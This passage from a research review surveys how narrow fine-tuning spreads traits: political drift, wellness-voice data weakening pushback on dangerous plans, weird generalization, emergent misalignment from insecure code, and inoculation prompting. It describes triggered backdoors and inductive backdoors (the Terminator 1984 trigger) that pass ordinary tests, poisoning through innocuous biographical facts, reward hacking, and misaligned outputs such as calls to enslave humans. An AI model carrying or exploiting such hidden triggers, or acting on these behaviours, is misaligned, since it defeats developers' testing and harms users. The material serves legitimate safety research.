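| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left music | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model wrote that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The right-coded music model repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish power in at least one answer.

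The averages are harder to interpret, because balanced economics raised the score on right-wing prompts as much as right-leaning economics did, and right-leaning economics raised it slightly more on left-wing prompts than on right-wing ones. In a rerun with more answers per prompt, however, the right-leaning model scored higher (0.40) than the balanced one (0.29). The scoring rules probably explain some of the overlap. The judge measured how firmly a model resisted an extreme view, and a neutral or evasive answer counted as roughly 0.5, so a model that had merely stopped lecturing people about offensive premises would look more extreme. But right-coded music scored 0.65, which is too high for this to be the whole explanation.

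### What five examples can do

Amplification compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting:

$$A_k = \bar{\Delta}_k(m_{\text{ft}}) - \bar{\Delta}_k(m_{\text{fs}})$$

The subscripts stand for fine-tuned and few-shot. The few-shot prompt contained five training examples and an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. This instruction should make the gap smaller.

| Shift in points | Fine-tuned | Five examples |
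|---|---|---|
| Right economics, new economics questions | −26 | −21 |
| Right economics, ten other subjects | −20 | −1 |
| Left economics, new economics questions | +24 | +17 |
| Left economics, ten other subjects | +20 | +15 |

On economics itself, the examples produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, five left-leaning answers produced about three-quarters of the full leftward shift, while five right-leaning answers barely moved the model, even though they did lead it to give more right-leaning answers on economics.

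Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will shift a model. It would have poorly predicted the effect of fine-tuning on right-leaning economics. With the classical-music answers as examples, prompting moved the model about 11 points to the left on average, whereas fine-tuning on them moved it slightly to the right.

### A change of voice and a change of facts

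The food-safety datasets come closest to separating a text's style from its claims. For each of 100 questions, the researchers produced an accurate answer in scientific prose, an accurate answer in the voice of a wellness magazine, and a false answer in a similar voice. Both accurate answers about bacteria in food warn that the bacteria multiply quickly between 40 and 140°F. The false answer calls this range "more flexible than we're told" and recommends trusting one's senses.

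The next table shows how far each set moved GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 (scientific) to 100 (credulous).

| Subject | Accurate, scientific voice | Accurate, wellness voice | False, wellness voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −5 | +48 | +88 |
| General science | −3 | +24 | +91 |
| Religion and spirituality | −12 | +44 | +81 |
| Architecture and design | −19 | +53 | +71 |
| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | −27 | +27 | +59 |

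The judge scored style, not correctness, so the accurate wellness model could reach +48 on health just by keeping its voice. Comparing subjects is more informative. The voice alone produced three-quarters of the shift that voice and falsehood produced together on architecture, but about a quarter on general science. Training on false statements seems to have mattered most in subjects with facts to get wrong.

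Graham and colleagues also wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as giving up insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes. They scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74, the accurate scientific model 0.82, the accurate wellness model 0.58 and the false model 0.10. The voice of the training data can make a model correct people less firmly even when every statement in the data is true, much as warmth did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

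Training data without the wellness voice can also have this effect. A model trained on right-leaning answers to practical business questions scored 0.51, lower than the accurate wellness model. The much larger drop after false answers is harder to explain without the falsehoods, but the experiment didn't include false answers in scientific prose, so it can't show whether falsehoods would do as much damage without the wellness voice.

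Few-shot prompting gave the model little of that voice. Five accurate wellness answers in the prompt moved the original model by 10 points on new food-safety questions, while training moved it by 48. Since training had a much larger effect than prompting even on the trained subject, a large amplification score on other subjects doesn't necessarily mean that training is especially good at spreading a trait.

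### Realistic texts, another model and mixed data

Companies train models on workplace advice, but rarely on 200 answers from one school of economics. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant who stresses diversity and systemic causes, and it moved left about 90 per cent as far as the left-leaning economics model. The consultant-style answers discuss pronouns, disability and unequal promotion, so they are much closer to politics than a question about tax bases.

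Human-written texts had a smaller effect. Question-and-answer pages from conservative and libertarian American think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by 7 points to the right on average, and pages from progressive ones moved it by 11 to the left. Quirks of machine-written text therefore can't explain the whole effect.

The replication on Gemma-3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, was weaker than the description "directionally consistent" suggests. In the judged answers, training on left-leaning economics moved Gemma 9 points to the left. Right-leaning economics moved it 4 points to the right, but balanced economics moved it 6 and accurate scientific answers about food safety moved it 3. These results are therefore not evidence that the right-leaning slant caused the rightward shift. The forced-choice results did follow the expected order. Gemma chose the left-leaning option 21 per cent of the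 time after right-leaning economics, 32 per cent after balanced economics and 46 per cent after left-leaning economics.

Mixing in unrelated data weakens the political shifts, though unevenly. The researchers added 200 ordinary answers about programming and everyday tasks to each set of 200 economics answers. The leftward shift halved to 10 points and remained significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost vanished, falling to 2 points, and remained significant only on the environment and science. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. The original GPT-4.1 had also written the added answers, so training on them may have helped preserve its original tendencies.

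In Chen and colleagues' study, the model's political answers persisted under far heavier dilution, at one part in about fifty. They used a smaller, older model, trained it on openly political texts, and prompted it for political answers, so we can't draw a general rule from the two results about how much ordinary data is enough to prevent the effect.

### Weird generalization

Unlike political and wellness texts, a list of bird names contains neither opinions nor a recognisable voice. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

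They call such effects weird generalization. The bird names were all in use during the same period, though the data contains no dates. None of the names is gloomy, warm or right-wing, so a transfer of tone can't explain the result. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets of this kind in the original work, with effects that include other historical personas and a pro-Israel slant.

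In another experiment, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs containing facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, and trained a model on them. Each fact is harmless and fits many other people, so a reviewer who checked the pairs one at a time would have found nothing to remove. But Hitler is the only well-known person who fits all of them, and the trained model adopted his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

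In the Terminator experiment, a language model's goals also depended on the year it was given. In the first *Terminator* film, a machine arrives in 1984 to kill the heroine, and in the second, the same type of machine protects her son. The researchers trained the model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from its background knowledge. Tests that don't mention 1984 would miss the change.

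Examples in a prompt can produce some of these effects without any training. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that facts in the prompt led three open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters to take on personas, including the Terminator and American presidents. In one test, the model adopted the intended identity 60 per cent of the time. Adding contrary facts with the same tag as the persona's facts reduced this to zero, and adding contrary facts without the tag raised it to 72 per cent.

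The same method failed with the bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes from the original study. Biographical facts point to a single character the model knows well, while an old bird name only weakly suggests a period. When each example carries so little information, training may be necessary because it repeats the hint across the whole dataset and changes the weights. Ye and colleagues also point out that a list of bird names would look odd in a real training set, so these experiments are better evidence of what models can infer than of what commonly happens to commercial models.

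### Correlations among human opinions

In the political results, the trained models may only be reproducing a correlation in the text models first learn from, where people who favour free markets also tend to favour tough sentencing. The music results fit this explanation well. Six models from different companies, without the researchers' labels, sorted the music answers and the forced-choice options into left and right as intended in 92 per cent of cases. Models evidently already associate music with political stereotypes.

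The few-shot comparison supports the explanation for left-leaning economics. Five examples reproduced most of the shift without changing any weights, so GPT-4.1 must already have linked those answers to left-leaning views on other subjects. For right-leaning economics, the examples had almost no effect outside economics. Training may have created a new link, or the link may already have existed and GPT-4.1's training as an assistant may have suppressed it.

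Results from other models make this second reading plausible. Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of fine-tuning with those of putting eight examples in the prompt. The two sets of side effects were barely correlated in a Qwen chat model (0.16) but closely correlated in its base model (0.67). Turning the base model into an assistant seems to have changed how much it follows examples. A large amplification score may therefore reflect an assistant's resistance to prompting as much as anything fine-tuning added.

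Hunter and colleagues also tested directly whether correlations between traits in people predict how training a model on one trait changes its other traits. They had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how strongly 24 traits go together in people, and predictions based on these estimates had a correlation of 0.32 with the real changes. The changes in different models had a correlation of only about 0.69 with each other, so the researchers estimate that human psychology captures roughly half of what is predictable. Some predictions were clearly wrong. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology predicts.

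Graham and colleagues also asked the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose right, clockwise, starboard or east 47 per cent of the time, the right-leaning model 54 per cent and the left-leaning model 42 per cent. This fits human opinion even less well, since people who want lower taxes presumably don't turn right more often. The training answers avoided partisan vocabulary, so the models seem to have connected the economic views with the political label "right", and the label with the direction. Choices between east and west didn't change, so the researchers suspected a shallow association between words.

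## Harmful and beneficial conduct learned from narrow tasks

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to write code with security holes changed its answers about marriage, money and power. They call this effect emergent misalignment and first described it in February 2025. Unlike the economics and music answers that Graham and colleagues used, code expresses no opinions and hardly has a tone, so a model trained only on code has nothing obvious to carry over to a question about marriage.

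### The insecure-code experiment

The training data consist of 6,000 requests for code, each with a reply that contains a security vulnerability. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply copies it but also lets everyone on the computer read, change and run it. The replies contain only code, without comments, and the requests don't mention security.

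After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks. Betley and colleagues then gave it eight prompts unrelated to code, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world and statements that the user was bored or had had enough of their husband. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and filter out incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and violent or illegal advice.

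The rate depended heavily on the model. It rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, the newest model in the study, and was lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-4o. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba built for programming, it stayed below 10 per cent throughout training.

Beyond the eight prompts, the insecure-code models differed markedly from control models on TruthfulQA and on Machiavelli, which tests how often a model violates ethical norms in social decisions. They were also more likely to deceive.

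### What the controls rule out

To test whether fine-tuning on any code would cause this misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure programs written for the same kind of request. These models did not become misaligned in the same way, so the vulnerabilities must matter.

Another control kept the same insecure programs and changed only the requests, so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for a class on computer security. Models trained on these exchanges did not become broadly misaligned either. Giving flawed code to a class that needs it is helpful, but slipping it into an unsuspecting user's program is not. The researchers hypothesise that models generalise from the intent that the training replies seem to express. The same idea underlies inoculation prompting, in which developers add explicit requests for the harmful behaviour to the training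 data.

The third comparison was with jailbroken models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but, unlike the insecure-code models, didn't volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused explicit harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals, and a test that only counts refusals could miss it.

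Betley and colleagues also produced models that are misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A model's weights are the same with or without the trigger, so general damage from training can't explain its harmful answers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

A further experiment tested whether the effect depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It doesn't seem to, because a base version of the Qwen coding model also became misaligned after training on insecure code, much more so than after training on secure code. The trained base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a small web application that the model was asked to complete. Some of its answers are hard to classify, such as a script that makes a web page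 display "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a strange thing to tell someone. The researchers raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 to remove answers that were merely insecure code, and they advise caution about the exact rates.

Stopping training early wouldn't be a simple remedy. The researchers tested copies of the Qwen assistant every 10 training steps. For about 40 steps, the probability of choosing a misaligned answer changed in much the same way whether the code was secure or insecure. After that, it kept rising only in the models trained on insecure code. By then these models were already writing insecure code but still getting better at it, so a developer who stopped at step 40 would give up some of the skill the training was meant to teach.

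### Numbers, bad advice and cheating

The effect also occurs without training on code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and collected 14,927 of the results. They then trained new copies on these results without the instruction. The numbers often included ones with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The new copies also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one told to be a helpful assistant, gave almost no misaligned answers.

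Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on numbers. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. In one sports example, a user asks what gear matters most for kayaking in rapids, and the assistant answers that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary". The effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it was stronger in larger models except in the Gemma family. It appeared even with a low-rank adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combined all three datasets into a set of only 18,447 short conversations.

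*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports similar rates for OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Before training, more than 95 per cent of its answers were aligned. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40 per cent were misaligned. That is twice GPT-4o's rate after training on insecure code, although GPT-4o is much more capable. The two studies used different questions, but the gap suggests that the training data can matter as much as the model. Advice is also more similar than code to the questions researchers ask afterwards, so a model trained to give bad career advice has to generalise less to give bad advice about a marriage.

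Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to reward hack, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored instead of doing the task well. The tasks were harmless, but Betley and colleagues list the result among the replications of emergent misalignment. Cheating on a harmless task has little in common with recommending violence, except that people disapprove of both. The training data contained no dangerous advice for the models to copy, so this finding is harder to explain as a model repeating what it has read.

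Some results described as emergent misalignment concern a narrower change. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and counted refusals in seven areas. Refusals also fell in untargeted areas, such as bias, especially when the targeted area was safety. Adding a small amount of data from the affected areas largely restored the refusals. This spread of compliance is closer to jailbreaking than to a model recommending a hitman without being asked.

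Language models wrote at least part of almost all the harmful datasets, and human-written data causes emergent misalignment less reliably. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. They conclude that the format of a reply or the phrasing typical of models must contribute. Betley and colleagues also mention an OpenAI experiment in which incorrect answers written by people did cause broad misalignment, but mostly in models that had also become incoherent.

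The one-star restaurant reviews were written by people, so the assistant isn't the one complaining in them. If the harmful documents had little effect until somebody turned them into an assistant's replies, raw reviews may also change an assistant's conduct less than training it to write the same complaints as its own answers. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests the same, since beliefs about the self had the largest effect when the model produced them as its own replies.

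Ordinary data can weaken or reverse emergent misalignment. In work that Betley and colleagues cite, the misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. OpenAI also found that a small amount of further fine-tuning on good data could reverse it, even when the data were unrelated to the original harmful task.

### A model that knows nothing after 1930

The training data of modern models includes many texts about misaligned AI, from science fiction to research papers. When GPT-4o generates statements that AI should enslave humans, it may be imitating a role from these texts. A model trained without them would be a useful comparison.

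Talkie is such a model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe it as a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on texts from before 1931. It has read nothing about digital computers or software vulnerabilities. Vintage models could still solve some new programming problems when Levine and colleagues showed them several Python programs as examples and gave them 100 attempts at each problem. But a model can copy the form of a program without any idea of who might exploit it.

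An attempt in October 2026 to replicate emergent misalignment in Talkie reportedly needed harmful training data appropriate to the period of its training texts. This would be expected if a model has to recognise conduct as bad before it can generalise from it. Talkie would not distinguish a program that makes a file readable by everyone from any other string of symbols, but its training texts contain many quack doctors and swindlers. Period data may also have been needed because Talkie learns unfamiliar material badly. Comparing the effects of training Talkie on secure and insecure code, at equal skill in writing each, would help to separate the two explanations.

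If the effect occurs in Talkie, it doesn't require stories about computers turning against people. Such stories may still determine what form the misalignment takes in a modern model, for example whether it talks about enslaving humanity or selling worthless shares.

### How much the rates depend on the test

GPT-4o gave acceptable answers four times out of five after training on insecure code. The harmful answers recur across enough prompts to count as a disposition, and the original model never gave them. But the results don't suggest that the model consistently pursues a harmful plan, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

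A rate based on eight questions is also sensitive to the choice of questions. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to two of the questions 80 per cent of the time and never to the other six. Its overall rate is 20 per cent. Replacing one of those two questions with another that never produces a misaligned answer would halve the rate, although the model is the same. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate varied widely among the 44 questions of *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Questions about safety and harm generally produced the most misaligned answers. Those about everyday relationships or the model's view of the world produced fewer, but still a substantial number.

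Betley and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, or as text inside a Python program. The Python format led to misaligned answers even from models that had seemed unaffected. Resemblance to the training data therefore explains part of the rate of misaligned answers, much as it explained part of the shift in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't explain all of it in GPT-4o, which also gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. Because the rate depends partly on this resemblance, a low rate on plain questions is weak evidence that a model is safe in the setting it was trained in.

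Comparisons between models have similar problems. The Llama-3.1-8B models that Wu and colleagues trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers far less often than OLMo 3 7B, which is about the same size. The cause could be differences in the model, the advice, the training settings or the questions. The experiment with insecure code showed that even one model can give different results at different points in its initial training.

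In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that re-scoring the same answers with another judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment, and that the usual method doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. They built a test called EMERGE to address these problems. It replaces the single rate with eight, for behaviours such as deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans, and uses 3,202 items instead of a handful of questions. Two judges from different companies score the answers. For each training set, the researchers leave out items on the same subject, so they don't test a model trained on insecure code with requests for malware.

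The researchers applied the test to 8 open models and 13 training sets, 12 of which had a control with the same prompts and good answers. Models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment. This strongly supports the basic finding, because the harmful and harmless versions of a model had the same training questions and the same test questions. However, the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

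Domingues and colleagues also found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. In earlier work that they cite, training on insecure code led models to talk of seizing control and violating privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations. These results fit better with a broad shift towards bad conduct whose details depend on the training data than with one general "evil" trait that narrow training always brings out, which should produce more similar behaviour. This pattern resembles the mixture of valence and specific belief in Wu and colleagues' models.

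A more basic objection is that the models haven't acquired anything new. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that training on insecure code removes a model's restraint, allowing harmful answers that the assistant's training had suppressed. The jailbroken models count against this explanation, since they had lost much of their restraint but did not show the same broad misalignment. So do the base models, which had no such restraint to lose but became much more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code. Restraint probably does play some part. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment is stronger in "helpful-only" models, which have not had safety training. Safety training therefore seems to reduce the effect but isn't needed to produce it.

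### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

Good conduct learned on one task might spread to others, as bad conduct can. A small Harvard course project, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, found preliminary evidence that training a model on good answers about bioethics improved its answers about environmental policy. OpenAI ran a much larger test, which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

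The team used reinforcement learning to reward 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations in which these traits were hard to maintain, and criteria for scoring the answers. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, before important visitors tour the site. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

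These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The control started from the same model and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mixture.

On new conversations about the trained traits, the beneficial model scored 0.607 and the control 0.406. The beneficial model also did better than the control on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

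This first model's training data covered 12 domains, so its results can't show much about narrow training. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model, for which the 5 per cent came only from health conversations. It outperformed the control on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Some of the results follow, and higher scores always mean better conduct.

| Test | Control | Health-only training |
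|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The largest gain in the table, on cheating, is also the hardest to attribute to a change of style. A model that learns to sound careful about medicines might score better on questions about values, but sounding careful doesn't stop it from tampering with a coding test. The gain on emergent misalignment, the test closest to the insecure-code research, was not statistically significant. The control already scored well there, which left little room for improvement.

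To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, the researchers also trained a model on the same 5 per cent of conversations from all domains, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of the 10 tests they chose, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on 7. Exposure to difficult ethical situations was therefore not enough. Whether beneficial conduct spread depended on what the training rewarded, just as the effects of the insecure programs depended on whether the user had asked for them.

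Comparing the 5 per cent here with the 75 per cent of insecure code in the earlier experiment does not show that good conduct spreads more easily, because the experiments are too different. Secure programs directly contradict insecure ones, whereas the standard mixture probably contains little that contradicts honesty about health. The training methods also differ, and the OpenAI models had already learned to behave fairly well.

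The results also do not show that "being aligned" is a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores across a range of OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between two alignment tests. That is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that a model could easily be honest and still cheat on coding tasks.

Other ways of teaching good conduct have generalized less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned and misaligned AI before the usual assistant training. On tests where the model had to carry out tasks, it was indistinguishable from the baseline. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents, which seem to be a weak substitute for training the behaviour directly.

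### Does good conduct survive harmful training?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the beneficial model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment, and did the same to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's scores changed.

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With beneficial-trait training |
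|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the beneficial model. On average, its scores fell by 0.07 less than the other model's on the two health tests and by 0.26 less on the other three tests.

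The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, unlike the control from the main experiment. The difference could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general, and the beneficial 5 per cent may have contributed nothing. The researchers acknowledge this. Running the same harmful fine-tuning on the compute-matched control would show whether the beneficial data contributed to the difference.

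The test with harmful prompts did include the proper control. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the control model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful guidance raised both scores by about 0.09. The beneficial training made the model harder to push towards bad advice without making it less responsive to instructions in general, at least for medical prompts of this kind.

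## How the context of the training text limits or widens the effect

The insecure-code experiment with the security class suggested that the words around a training text can change what a model learns from it. Inoculation prompting, which two groups published independently in October 2025, uses this effect. In the training prompts, the developer includes a sentence requesting the unwanted trait, then leaves that sentence out when people use the model.

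### Asking for the trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on two harmless traits, answering in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on simple maths problems whose answers had both traits, and the model then showed both on unrelated subjects. They trained a second model on the same data, but with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's first message. When tested without that sentence, the second model answered in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals during training instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

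They think the method works because the added sentence makes the trait less surprising. Training pushes a model hardest where its predictions are worst. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, and the model gives Spanish a probability of 1 per cent at the start of an answer. Each example then pushes it towards Spanish by 0.99. If the added sentence has already raised the probability to 95 per cent, the push is only 0.05. The added sentence doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals is as strong as before.

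If this is right, the prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Training with the prompt "You are Bob" kept the model from picking up Spanish about as well as a prompt asking for Spanish outright. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

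Adding the same prompt during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment caused by three datasets. One of these contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes without the prompt caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes caused none. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice even in odd tastes, and that the prompt accounts for it. But some of the answers they counted as misaligned may have been merely strange, because they counted any answer that scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment, while Wu and colleagues required a score below 30.

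### Rating restaurant reviews

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned. In one example, a diner complains about the service and calls the sushi disgusting. The listed topics are food and service, and the correct score is 0.

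The researchers filtered the training data so that every review mentioning ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. A model could therefore narrow down the score by checking whether "ambiance" was in the list of topics. In the test data the link was reversed, so this shortcut led to wrong answers. The researchers calculated accuracy for each score and then averaged the results, over at least ten training runs.

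| Sentence added to the prompt | When | Accuracy on the reversed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Training | Best; recovers most of what the shortcut cost |
| "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." | Training | Lowest of the six ambiance prompts, but well above the next row |
| "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category." | Testing only | Little better than no added sentence |
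| The first sentence with "shoe size" in place of "ambiance" | Training | Much worse than the ambiance version |

The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the exact figures. The accuracy axis on its chart of nine training prompts runs from 50 to 70 per cent, so the choice of prompt changed accuracy by very roughly 20 points.

Wichers and colleagues also measured how much each sentence made the untrained model rely on ambiance. This had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training, as expected if a sentence works by making the shortcut unsurprising. In three other experiments the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. A Qwen base model was an exception. It didn't cheat on coding tasks when prompted to, presumably because it followed instructions poorly, but training with the same prompts still reduced its cheating.

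The best sentence describes the data and does not ask the model to do anything wrong. The prompt seems to work more by letting the model predict the scores than by giving it permission to misbehave. The topic list made the link unusually easy to find, but the method also worked in a version based on food with no list. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) later built a similar set from the same reviews, with 4,038 training examples and 4,279 test cases that break the pattern.

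The experiment shows that a set of reviews can teach a model a rule that no single review contains, and that one sentence can largely prevent this. But reliance on ambiance isn't a tone or an opinion, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained this way would write more warmly about candlelit restaurants, let alone about trams.

### Hostile replies and flattery

An experiment with Reddit posts is closer to the case of one-star reviews. Wichers and colleagues trained another Qwen base model on 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and abusive. When the training prompts asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response", the trained model wrote less abusive replies to neutral prompts. Milder requests helped less, and a request for text that would trigger a moderation system didn't help at all.

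By the same logic, a model trained on one-star reviews should be less hostile elsewhere if every training prompt asks for an angry one-star review than if the prompts don't. Nobody seems to have tested this. The Reddit model replied only to posts like those in its training data, so the result doesn't show whether its tone changed on other subjects.

In another experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. After this training, the model also confirmed wrong answers. Prompts that asked for praise during training reduced the praise but not the agreement, even though the model had learned both from the same replies. To reduce the agreement, the researchers had to tell the model to behave as if the user's answer was correct.

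The prompt's wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked badly. The explanation based on surprise doesn't obviously predict this, since some prompts had very different effects in training even though they made the untrained model agree about equally often.

### When the prompt comes back

An inoculated model has still trained on the unwanted trait, and a suitable prompt can bring it out again. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model looked well behaved without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers after that prompt.

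They also used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate models against the Hitler persona from the weird-generalization experiments. The training examples included a request for answers in an unusual format, and the researchers included the same request when they asked each model its name. Models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Of ten inoculated models, four never did so and three did so at most 1 per cent of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

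The result of the security-class experiment also depends on how the test questions are presented. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found almost no misalignment on plain questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3 per cent. Models trained on secure code still gave almost none.

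Diluting harmful data can hide misalignment in the same way. After training on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. In another test, one fifth of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip.

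Dubiński and colleagues suggest that narrow training both shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and adds behaviour tied to features of the training context. Inoculation and dilution mostly reduce the general shift. The remaining behaviour appears only in certain contexts, but it isn't limited to the subject of the training data. For example, the model that misbehaves when the context is a fishing trip gives bad answers in that context on subjects unrelated to recipes.

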